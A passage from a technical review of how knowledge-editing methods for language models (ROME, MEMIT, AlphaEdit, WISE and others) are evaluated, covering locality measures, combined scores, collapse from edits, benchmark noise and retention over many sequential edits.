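Whether this change matters depends on how people use the model. If it always outputs its most probable token, the answer is the same as before. If it samples from its probabilities, it now produces "French" 40% of the time instead of 60%.

The measures can also disagree in the other direction. If the two leading answers had probabilities of 0.40 and 0.39 and the edit swapped them, top-1 overlap would fall to zero, while KL divergence would be only about 0.0003 nats.

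KL divergence depends on which model comes first in the formula. With the original model first, it mainly penalises lost probability on tokens that were likely under the original. With the edited model first, it mainly penalises added probability on tokens that were unlikely under the original, and the worked case gives 0.121 nats. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, also put the edited model first, for models that read images and text. They report $\exp(-D_{\text{KL}})$, so that 1 means no change.

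Li and colleagues also compare each model with the one just before the latest edit, not with the original, which can hide gradual drift. Suppose each of 100 edits lowers the probability of a correct answer by half a percentage point, so that it falls from 90% to 40%. If we group all other answers together, every step scores above 0.999, but comparing the last model with the original would give about 0.47.

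### Losses that gains can cancel

A low drawdown can be misleading because drawdown is a net figure. Mitchell and colleagues found an accuracy drawdown below 0.001 on the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL for all four editors they tried, including plain fine-tuning. They didn't take this as proof that the edits were harmless. They suggest that the model may not have finished learning to answer questions, so each edit may also have trained it a little more on that task.

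Accuracy against a reference has the same weakness. Results from Fang and colleagues in the *HoReN* paper suggest that it also depends heavily on the questions. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B with AlphaEdit, locality was 0.74 on ZsRE, whose test questions are unrelated to the edits. It was 0.19 on WikiBigEdit, whose test questions share subjects with the edited facts. Their own editor, HoReN, scored 0.99 on ZsRE and 0.65 on WikiBigEdit. The two datasets also differ in their edits, so how closely the questions relate to the edits may not explain the whole gap.

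### CounterFact+ puts the edit before the question

A tester can also make side effects more visible by changing the text before a question. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre before "Obama was born in", the edited model completed it with "Rome". They call such edits "loud facts".

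CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts don't mention the edited subject, so they rarely trigger this. CounterFact+ places the edit statement before each of them. For example, the prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is" becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct completion is still "French".

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made single edits with three editors. FT-L is fine-tuning of one layer with a limit on how far each weight can move. The table gives the neighbourhood score, first on CounterFact and then on CounterFact+:

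| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.78 → 0.52 | 0.83 → 0.63 |
| FT-L | 0.71 → 0.38 | 0.79 → 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.76 → 0.14 | 0.79 → 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 → 0.32 | 0.82 → 0.40 |

On the original prompts, all three editors scored within four points of the unedited GPT-J, and MEMIT did best. With the added sentence, FT-L did best, while ROME scored 30 points below the unedited model and MEMIT 23 points below.

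The unedited model is the right baseline because its score also falls when the sentence is added. The sentence contains the word "English", and language models tend to repeat words they have just read. On GPT-J this effect accounts for 20 points of ROME's 46-point fall. Testing a sentence that names Darrieux but no language would separate the effect of mentioning the subject from the effect of mentioning the new answer in the remaining 26 points.

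The subject is a likely trigger because ROME writes its edit at the end of the subject's name, so any text that contains "Danielle Darrieux" can activate the edit, whatever question follows. FT-L's better result comes with weaker generalization, and an edit that activates less often has fewer chances to cause side effects. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, the same kind of constrained fine-tuning carried over to only 47.9% of rewordings, compared with 99.1% for ROME.

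Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added KL divergence because the neighbourhood score compares only two answers. For example, the Louvre edit also raised the score of "Vatican", which a comparison between "Paris" and "Rome" can't detect. With the added sentence, the divergence rose about fivefold after ROME on GPT-J and about elevenfold after MEMIT.

However, their absolute values don't fit their formula. On CounterFact+, the unedited GPT-J gave the correct answer a probability that was on average 0.11 higher than that of the edited answer. After ROME, it was 0.12 lower. That shift requires an average divergence of at least 0.026 nats, but they report 0.000018. They probably averaged over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of summing, which the formula requires. This doesn't affect comparisons between the editors they tested, but their values can't be compared with those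 in other papers.

### Reference answers that the model never gave

The newest detailed criticism of locality scores is about the reference answers. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put a sample of 2,000 ZsRE locality questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A judge model, gpt-5-nano, found that only 33% of the model's written answers agreed with the dataset's. For the other two thirds, the test measures whether an edit preserved knowledge that the unedited model hadn't shown.

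They then scored the unedited model separately on the two groups of questions, and did the same for CounterFact, where 51% of the answers agreed:

| Score of the unedited model | Answers that agree | Answers that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, exact match | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ZsRE, token match under teacher forcing | 40.6 | 37.6 |
| CounterFact, exact match | 35.7 | 0.0 |
| CounterFact, old answer against new | 97.6 | 81.2 |

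Token match scores barely differ between questions the model can answer and those it can't. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the same leak that inflates edit success under teacher forcing. Exact match, by contrast, is too strict and marks nearly all of Llama's correct answers to ZsRE questions wrong because they don't reproduce the reference string, as when a model writes "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

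Comparing the old and new answers does better, with a 16-point difference between the groups. But a model that doesn't know the answer still passes 81% of the time, because it only has to prefer the old answer to one particular wrong one.

Liu and colleagues therefore propose dropping reference answers and comparing the edited model with the original. They use KL divergence, which they don't claim is new, and top-$k$ overlap, a percentage that is easier to interpret. Top-1 overlap is close to the retain accuracy that De Cao and colleagues introduced in 2021, but it covers only the first token of the answer.

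### Changing the strength of the preservation penalty

To test the measures, Liu and colleagues needed a series of edits that disturb the model by different amounts. They used MEMIT and varied $\lambda$, the weight on preserving other knowledge, from 1.5 million down to 150. For each value they made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single batch. The CounterFact results, in percent except for KL divergence, were:

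| $\lambda$ | Exact match | Old answer against new | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.3 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 |
| 150,000 | 23.8 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 |
| 15,000 | 23.4 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 |
| 1,500 | 23.1 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 |
| 150 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 |

From the strongest penalty to the weakest, the score from comparing answers falls by 2.6 points and top-1 overlap falls by 21.3. At the usual setting of 15,000, the most probable first token has changed on nearly a quarter of the questions, although the comparison score is only 1.6 points below the unedited model's.

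As $\lambda$ fell to 15,000, accuracy on ZsRE rose even though top-1 overlap fell to 43.6%. Token match rose from 38.5% in the unedited model to 43.4%, and exact match from 0.2% to 5.2%. Mitchell and colleagues' explanation for T5 would also fit here. ZsRE edits pair a question with a short answer, so 2,000 of them may teach the model to reply with a bare name, which raises exact match.

Liu and colleagues summarise how well each measure follows the penalty with Kendall's $\tau$. It takes every pair of rows and checks whether two measures put them in the same order:

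$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The reference signal is the size of MEMIT's penalty term. On CounterFact, KL divergence and top-$k$ overlap score a perfect 1.00, the comparison of answers 0.87, and exact match 0.20.

Liu and colleagues report $\tau$ without its sign. This makes sense for KL divergence, which should rise as the other measures fall, but it hides the most striking result on ZsRE, where accuracy mostly rose as the edits disturbed the model more. The signed values there are −0.73 for exact match and −0.60 for token match, but they are published as 0.73 and 0.60, which look like moderately good scores. The case against reference accuracy is therefore stronger than the paper's summary suggests.

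### How far the new measures can be trusted

The case against comparing old and new answers is weaker. Six rows make 15 pairs, and a value of 0.87 means the comparison ordered 14 of them correctly. The exception is the pair made up of the unedited model and the lightest edit, which differ by 0.4 points.

Its low sensitivity is also partly specific to Llama. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other models and describe the findings as generally consistent, but the comparison of answers did much better there. These are the CounterFact results as $\lambda$ falls from 1.5 million to 150:

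| Model | Old answer against new | Top-1 overlap | Kendall's $\tau$ for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 89.7 → 87.1 | 95.4 → 74.1 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 XL | 77.8 → 68.4 | 95.6 → 57.9 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.5 → 68.5 | 92.4 → 53.8 | 1.00 |

On the Qwen model, the comparison fell by 17 points and ordered every pair correctly. Top-1 overlap still covers a wider range, but a measure's accuracy depends on how large its differences are relative to chance variation, and the study gives no error bars for either measure.

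The reference signal also favours the new measures. The editor's penalty records how much the edit changes internal outputs, while KL divergence and top-$k$ overlap record how much it changes the final ones. We would expect three measures of change to agree closely, so their agreement doesn't show that more change means more lost knowledge, which most users care about. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the penalty doesn't fully determine locality, but consider it a reasonable guide.

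On ZsRE, an edited model might answer "Hugo Weaving" where the original began "The actor who played him was". This changes the first token without changing the knowledge, and could account for some of the fall in top-1 overlap to 43.6%. Reference accuracy wrongly rejects "MIT", and top-1 overlap also counts a switch from "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" to "MIT" as a change. Liu and colleagues had a judge that could recognise equivalent answers, but they report its verdicts only for the unedited model. Judging the edited model's answers to the same questions would have helped to separate new wording from lost facts.

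Both new measures use only the model's prediction for the first token of the answer. This avoids the leak from teacher forcing, but the measures do not detect a change from "Illinois Institute of Technology" to "Illinois State University", because both names start with "Illinois". If a chat model starts most of its replies with "The", the first token may carry little information about the fact.

This limitation may explain one result in the study. Liu and colleagues ran ten editors on Llama. On CounterFact, WISE had the highest top-1 overlap, at 97.7%, but the second-lowest score for old against new answers, at 83.4%, compared with 89.3% for the unedited model. That score uses every token of the two answers. WISE switches its memory of edits on or off separately for each token, so it may have left the first token unchanged and altered later ones. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

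The new measures reveal differences that comparing answers misses. AlphaEdit and MEMIT score almost the same when answers are compared, at 87.2% and 87.7%, but AlphaEdit's KL divergence is 0.63 to MEMIT's 0.43, and its top-1 overlap is 71.2% to MEMIT's 76.8%. AlphaEdit's proof that preserved knowledge stays unchanged therefore doesn't carry over to these test questions.

Liu and colleagues also argue that a good measure should rank editors similarly on different datasets. On Llama, the rankings by top-1 overlap on CounterFact and ZsRE agree with a $\tau$ of 0.97, compared with −0.09 for the older scores. The −0.09 isn't a fair test of either older score, because the CounterFact ranking uses the comparison of answers and the ZsRE ranking uses token match. Exact match, which they used on both datasets, gets 0.28. Top-1 overlap is less stable on the other models, with a $\tau$ of 0.73 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct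 and 0.47 on GPT-2 XL.

All five measures can help, but for different purposes. KL divergence and top-$k$ overlap detect changes well if the tester can see the model's output probabilities. The tester then needs a judge or a reference answer to decide whether a change did any harm.

### Why locality needs edit success beside it

The results of the experiment with $\lambda$ do not include how many edits succeeded at each setting. A stronger penalty also weakens the edit, and an editor that does nothing has perfect locality by every measure that compares the edited model with the original. The top-1 overlap of 95.4% at $\lambda = 1{,}500{,}000$ may therefore partly reflect edits that hardly took effect.

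WISE comes close to this in the comparison of ten editors. On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its edit success was only 18.0%, compared with 7.6% for the unedited model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its edit success was 13.8%, compared with 13.7% without editing, and its top-1 overlap was 99.4%. WISE was designed for edits that arrive one after another, so a single batch of 2,000 may have put it at a disadvantage.

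Many papers combine edit success and locality into one number, and the result depends on the kind of average. The harmonic mean of $n$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is

$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{s_n}}$$

A low score has a large reciprocal, so it pulls the harmonic mean down much further than the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. The next table applies both to the Llama results on CounterFact:

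| Editor | Edit success | Top-1 overlap | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.6 | 100 | 53.8 | 14.1 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 97.7 | 57.9 | 30.4 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 61.2 | 80.2 | 75.7 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 76.8 | 87.1 | 85.9 |

With the arithmetic mean, a model with no edits scores 53.8, and WISE scores about two thirds as high as MEMIT. With the harmonic mean, WISE scores only about one third as high. The editors rank in the same order either way, but the harmonic mean makes it much clearer that WISE rarely made the requested edits.

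Meng and colleagues introduced CounterFact with a combined score, the harmonic mean of edit success, generalisation and the neighbourhood score. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-J scored 100, 96.6 and 10.3 on the three. The arithmetic mean is 69.0, even though the model got nearly 90% of the neighbours wrong. The harmonic mean is 25.5, but the unedited GPT-J gets 23.6, so a model that accepts every edit and damages most neighbours scores almost the same as an unedited one. A combined score can show that something is wrong, but readers need the separate scores to identify the problem.

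Fang and colleagues use the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of reliability, generalisation and locality. It penalises low scores more than the arithmetic mean does and less than the harmonic mean. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, the three averages compare as follows:

| Editor | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
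| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| WISE | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

GRACE fails on almost every rewording, yet its arithmetic mean is level with WISE's. The geometric mean also exaggerates tiny differences between scores near zero. After 100 edits, GRACE's generalisation score was 0.01 instead of 0.02 and its other two scores were unchanged, but its combined score was 0.21 instead of 0.27.

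The choice of locality measure can matter as much as the choice of average. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the harmonic means for MEMIT and PMET are 92.3 and 90.9 when the locality score compares old and new answers, and 85.9 and 75.7 when it measures top-1 overlap. The gap between the two editors grows from 1.4 points to 10.2.

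## Measuring damage to general abilities

Locality questions check a few answers, but an edit can also damage a model's ability to write or reason. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it named Microsoft instead of Apple as the maker of a product called Motion. The edited model had a perfect locality score, but its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 70.8% to 54.6%, close to guessing. Another edit changed the location the model gave for Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto. After that edit, the locality score was zero, but PIQA accuracy stayed at 70.8%.

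Yang and colleagues blame the small number of locality questions and the simple task, which requires completing only a few tokens. Averages can also hide rare collapses. ROME made GPT-2 XL collapse on 77 CounterFact edits, about 0.35% of the dataset's records. Even if all 77 failed the locality test, the average would fall by only about a third of a percentage point.

### Perplexity as a quick check

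Running benchmarks after every edit takes too long, so Yang and colleagues proposed measuring perplexity on ordinary text instead. They collected 10,000 English sentences from sources such as books, Wikipedia and web pages, with subsets of 50 and 1,000 for faster checks. To test the measure, they edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7b to produce versions of each at 23 levels of perplexity, and ran benchmarks on them. Versions with higher perplexity generally scored lower. They count a model as collapsed if its perplexity is above 1,000.

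Serious damage can occur below this threshold. After MEMIT made 107 ordinary CounterFact edits in sequence, the perplexity of Llama-2-7b had risen only from 37 to 100. But its accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, had fallen from 68.1% to 49.2%, and its score on the Natural Questions dataset from 18.6% to 1.2%. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe MEMIT as preserving the model's capabilities in this test.

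### Why one ROME edit could break a model

A single ROME edit made GPT-J collapse in 85 cases and Llama-2-7b in 21. The worst cases left all three models close to guessing:

| Model | Perplexity | PIQA (guessing: 50%) | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8 → 52.7 | 44.6 → 0.0 |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4 → 51.9 | 61.4 → 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7b | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5 → 50.9 | 68.1 → 0.1 |

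On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, most of the harmful edits had a single common word as their subject, placed at the very start of the prompt, such as "Canada". This turned out to be a clue to a fault in ROME's code. If $C$ is the average of $kk^T$ over a sample of keys, ROME's weight change is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}$$

*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the collapses to code that used the key averaged over several short texts, $\bar{k}$, in some places and the key from the bare prompt, $k^u$, in others. The denominator in the weight-update formula is always positive when the same key is used throughout, but mixing the two keys can bring it close to zero, which makes the weight change very large.

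For example, let $C$ be the identity matrix, $\bar{k} = (1, 0)$, and $r$ the gap between the wanted value and the current output. If $k^u$ is also $(1, 0)$, then $\Delta = r\,(1, 0)$. If $k^u$ is $(0.01, 1)$, the denominator is 0.01 and $\Delta = 100r\,(1, 0)$. The output at $k^u$ still changes by $r$, so the edit succeeds, but the output at another key, $(1, 1)$, changes by $100r$, compared with $r$ in the first case.

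*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found that the two kinds of key differed greatly in the collapse cases. A subject at the start of a GPT-2 XL or GPT-J prompt has no token before it, whereas Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b start every prompt with a special token. With that token removed, these three models also collapsed on the edits that had broken GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

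The corrected version, r-ROME, uses one kind of key throughout. It prevents the sudden collapses, but *Rebuilding ROME* reports that abilities still decline as edits accumulate. The fault also can't explain damage from editors that don't use ROME's formula. After 107 ordinary edits in sequence, Llama-2-7b had a perplexity of about 2,200 with constrained fine-tuning and 44,600 with MEND.

### Abilities as edits accumulate

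Early in 2024, Gu and colleagues reported that editing can hurt general abilities, on tasks such as question answering. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, then ran broader benchmarks after up to 1,000 CounterFact edits in sequence. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, for Llama-2-7b, which scored 45.9% before editing:

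| Editor | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | not reported |
| MEMIT | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 38.2 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PMET | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 |
| MEND | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 |

Guessing would score 25%, but scores of zero were possible because Li and colleagues had the model write its answers, and a badly damaged model writes nothing or nonsense. Yang and colleagues' collapsed models stayed near 25% on multiple choice, which suggests that their test always picked the most probable option. A score of 25% on that kind of test can therefore mean the same damage as a score of zero when the model writes its answers.

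The results depend heavily on the model. PMET left Llama-2-7b's scores intact after 1,000 edits but reduced Mistral-7B's to zero after 20. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models suffer less, but their results for the Pythia family don't show this. After ten ROME edits, MMLU accuracy was still 25.5% for the 1-billion-parameter model but 2.6% for the 12-billion-parameter model.

Independent tests of MEND also gave conflicting results. Yang and colleagues found that it destroyed Llama-2-7b within 107 edits, whereas Li and colleagues found no loss of ability after 1,000, although both used CounterFact and the same editing library, EasyEdit. Li and colleagues don't report edit success for these runs, so MEND's edits may have had little effect or may not have accumulated. Yang and colleagues saw low edit success without collapse when they used MEMIT to apply 107 especially harmful edits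 to GPT-2 XL, of which only 23 succeeded.

### How large a drop must be

A benchmark score varies by chance with the questions it happens to include. If accuracy is about $p$ on $n$ questions, two scores from separate samples should differ by less than

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

about 95% of the time when nothing has changed. Li and colleagues give the size of each test, so we can calculate this limit for the unedited Llama-2-7b:

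| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Drop that exceeds chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 | 45.9 | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 14.4 | 2.7 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 59.2 | 4.0 points |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 25.2 | 4.3 points |

MEMIT's loss of 1.6 points on MMLU after 100 edits is probably real. PMET's loss of 1.2 points on GSM8K after 1,000 edits could be chance. With only 100 questions and accuracy near 50%, a loss of up to 14 points could be chance.

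These limits are cautious because testers normally ask the same questions before and after editing. Suppose $b$ right answers become wrong and $c$ wrong answers become right. The drop is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. If 400 MMLU answers change in these ways, a drop of about 0.3 points is enough to distinguish from chance. However, papers rarely report $b$ and $c$. Neither calculation includes the variation due to the choice and order of edits, which testers can only check by repeating the experiment with different edits and orders.

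### Rankings that depend on the scoring and the batch size

Editors differ in both how much damage they do and how well their edits work, and Pohl and colleagues measured the two together. They compared MEMIT and LoRA with two editors that only add text to the prompt. The in-context editor inserts every edit in the batch, and the context retriever inserts the four edits most similar to the question. The team tested all four editors on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, with 2,048 examples from each of ZsRE, CounterFact, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, and applied the edits in batches of 1, 16, 64, 512 and 2,048.

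The first comparison kept the batch size at 16 and changed only the scoring. These are the percentages for GPT-J on CounterFact:

| Scoring | In-context | Retriever | MEMIT | LoRA | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token match, teacher forcing | 39.1 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 9.5 |
| New answer more probable than old | 79.4 | 80.0 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Target appears in 20 generated tokens | 51.1 | 50.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

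MEMIT ranks first on the probability comparison, CounterFact's usual score, but last on token match and third on generated text. Its ranks on GPT-2 XL are the same. On RippleEdits, the unedited GPT-J scores 54.3% by string matching, higher than every editor. The dataset includes questions that test for forgetting, and the unedited model passes those by design.

The ranking also changes with the batch size, even when the scoring stays the same. These are the GPT-J results for ZsRE, scored by token match, and MQuAKE, scored by string matching:

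| Dataset and batch size | In-context | Retriever | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, 1 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 72.6 | 76.3 |
| ZsRE, 64 | 77.1 | 73.3 | 73.1 | 75.7 |
| ZsRE, 2,048 | 50.2 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 68.6 |
| MQuAKE, 1 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| MQuAKE, 64 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 13.3 |
| MQuAKE, 2,048 | 6.9 | 10.7 | 11.7 | 22.2 |

The in-context editor falls behind in large batches because the edits no longer all fit in the prompt and some are cut off. Pohl and colleagues tuned LoRA for batches of 16, so its results at other sizes may reflect its settings more than the method.

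General damage was measured by running LAMBADA, HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), WikiText perplexity and several other benchmarks on the edited models. Only LAMBADA and HellaSwag showed clear differences between the editors. One reason is that GPT-J was already close to chance on many of the others, such as CommonsenseQA, where it scored 20.8% on five-option questions. With 2,048 edits in one batch, LAMBADA accuracy on GPT-J fell from 68.3% to 66.8% with MEMIT, 66.0% with the retriever, 63.8% with the in-context editor and 47.4% with LoRA. MEMIT did far less damage here than in Li and colleagues' test, but that test used a different model, Llama-2-7b, and applied its edits one at a time.

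The WikiText results show how perplexity can mislead. For MEMIT and both prompt-based editors, perplexity fell from about 4.8 or 4.9 in small batches to 2.7 at a batch size of 2,048, which would normally mean that the model had greatly improved. Three such different editors are unlikely to have all improved it this much. Pohl and colleagues split the benchmarks into chunks and ran one chunk after each batch of edits, so the fall probably comes from how they combined the chunks.

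### False matches in longer answers

Pohl and colleagues also checked string matching against human judgement on 200 examples. In one, an edited model had to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" with "Rome". It wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament, and three sentences later that he was born in Rome. String matching counted this as correct because "Rome" appeared in the sentence about his birthplace.

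False matches became more common beyond about 30 generated tokens. They gave the context retriever an advantage and were largely why its score rose with answer length. The method rarely missed correct answers, though one that began with "Lithium" did not match "lithium" until the word appeared again in lower case.

At 24 tokens, string matching agreed with the human raters on 88% to 92% of examples, depending on the dataset. A judge model with 32 billion parameters agreed on 90% to 96%, and one with 7 billion on only 63% to 76%. The sample isn't typical, because in 150 of the 200 examples at least one editor first produced a match in the second half of a 64-token answer.

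### AlphaEdit beyond 3,000 edits

The AlphaEdit paper claims that the method preserves general abilities over thousands of sequential edits, and tests it on up to 3,000. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reran the code and extended the test to 10,000 edits. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, edit success, generalisation and specificity were all within about 1.1 points of the published values on Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

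The benchmark results were less reassuring. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and range from 0 to 1. SST tests sentiment recognition, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions.

| Model and benchmark | Before | 1,000 edits | 3,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3-8B, SST | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
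| Llama-3-8B, BoolQ | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| GPT-J, BoolQ | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The original claim therefore largely holds for Llama-3-8B up to 3,000 edits, but fails for Llama-3.2-3B within the first 1,000. Suresh and Hariharan write that no model showed an abrupt drop, but their scores for Llama-3.2-3B did drop abruptly. They give no test sizes for these benchmarks, so small changes, such as the rise from 0.61 to 0.68, are hard to interpret.

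After 2,000 edits, the two Llama models had MMLU scores of 0.62 and 0.09, a difference that the usual editing scores would not have revealed. Both models had an edit success above 97%, and their CounterFact specificity was similar, at 69.0% and 66.5%.

After 5,000 edits on CounterFact, edit success fell to between 48% and 49% on all four models, but GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits. GPT-J's benchmark scores show no matching dip, so an error in the 5,000-edit evaluation seems at least as likely as a real recovery.

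Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the published scores for generated text. On Llama-3-8B, the edited model scored 3.4 for similarity to reference texts instead of the published 32.4, but the unedited model scored only 3.6, which suggests a fault in the test. Replacing the code that generates text appeared to fix the problem for the unedited model, but the edited model's output remained incoherent. They leave open whether the code or the edits caused this.

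AlphaEdit also failed on some newer model designs. On Gemma-2-2B, token match fell from 10.9% to 0.4% on the edited ZsRE questions and from 12.4% to 0.5% on unrelated questions. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma's rescaling of each block's output breaks the guarantee for preserved knowledge. But if the output for a preserved key doesn't change, its rescaled version doesn't either. The rescaling could therefore explain why the model doesn't learn the new facts, but not by itself why it loses old answers.

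### Safety behaviour and shifted inputs

A damaged model can appear safer than an intact one. Li and colleagues used ToxiGen, a hate speech recognition test with two possible answers, and found that Mistral-7B's score rose from 42.5% to 56.7% after 100 ROME edits, even though its MMLU score was then zero. Many of the collapsed models scored either 43.3% or 56.7% on ToxiGen. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if some models gave one answer to every question and the others always gave the opposite answer.

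The conclusion that a few dozen edits already weaken safety is also uncertain, because the lower scores could reflect noise or general damage. After 20 ROME edits, the TruthfulQA score of Llama-2-7b-chat had fallen from 30.2% to 29.1%, a drop well within chance variation. After 50 edits it had fallen to 25.0%, more than chance would likely explain, but by then the model's MMLU score had also fallen from 45.2% to 27.0%.

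The AlphaEdit study used XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B scored 0.84 after 5,000 edits and 0.33 from 6,000 onwards, and the other three models also settled at 0.33. If a test has equal numbers of both kinds of request and F1 is averaged over the two, a model that treats every request alike scores 0.33. Suresh and Hariharan describe some of these flat scores as stability, but the scores probably mean that the model no longer distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. A score of 0.33 doesn't show whether the model refuses everything or nothing, which matters a great deal for safety.

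Standard benchmarks can also miss a loss of robustness, because they don't alter their questions. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy from 60% to 59% on ordinary questions, but from 50% to 42% on the same questions with spelling mistakes. A benchmark with only the ordinary questions would miss the eight-point loss. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Brown and colleagues, *Edit at Your Own Risk*, which found that edits generally reduce robustness to such changes in the input, by an amount that depends on the editor and on where in the model it makes the edit.

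## Keeping many edits in one model

Someone who corrects one fact in a model will usually want to correct others later without losing the first correction. To test whether edits last, a researcher applies $N$ edits to the same model and then asks it about all $N$. The researcher can apply them in one batch or in sequence, either singly or in small batches. Repeated edits can also damage a model's general abilities, and a model that no longer writes sensible text can't give any of the new answers.

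### Success after each edit and success at the end

Let $f_i$ be the model after the $i$-th edit, and let $S(f, x, y)$ score model $f$'s answer to question $x$ against the target $y$. A tester can compute two averages over the same edits:

$$S_{\text{immediate}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S(f_i, x_i, y_i), \qquad S_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S(f_N, x_i, y_i)$$

When a model is edited many times, evaluators can test each edit's question right after that edit, then test all the questions again on the final model. The drop in score between the two tests is the net loss from forgetting. The final score alone can't distinguish edits that never worked from edits that worked and were later lost.

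Suppose a tester makes three batches of 20 edits and retests every earlier batch after each new one. The table gives invented counts of correct answers.

| Edits | After batch 1 | After batch 2 | After batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Batch 2 | | 12 | 8 |
| Batch 3 | | | 10 |

The diagonal adds up to 38 of 60, so immediate success is 63%. The last column adds up to 24 of 60, so final success is 40%. To draw a retention curve for batch 1, the tester plots 80%, 50% and 30% against 0, 20 and 40 later edits. The diagonal also falls, from 80% to 60% to 50%, so the model became harder to edit. Papers more often plot final success against the total number of edits. That line isn't a retention curve, because it falls both when earlier edits are lost and when new edits fail.

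In the Mirage study, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to put 100 QAEdit facts into Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20, and retested the earlier batches after each new one. Success on the first batch started high but dropped sharply as they added later batches. The later batches also had lower success rates even when first added.

### How one edit disturbs another

ROME treats a weight matrix as a store of key-value pairs, which shows why forgetting happens. Suppose the store starts empty, $W = 0$, and receives two edits with keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ of length 1 and values $v_1$ and $v_2$. The overlap between the keys is $c = k_1^T k_2$, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical.

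The smallest change that makes the store return $v_1$ for $k_1$ is $W_1 = v_1 k_1^T$. For the second key, this store already returns $W_1 k_2 = c\,v_1$, so the second edit has to close a gap of $v_2 - c\,v_1$. The smallest change that does so gives

$$W_2 = v_1 k_1^T + (v_2 - c\,v_1)\,k_2^T$$

The second key now returns exactly $v_2$. The first returns

$$W_2 k_1 = v_1 + c\,(v_2 - c\,v_1) = (1 - c^2)\,v_1 + c\,v_2$$

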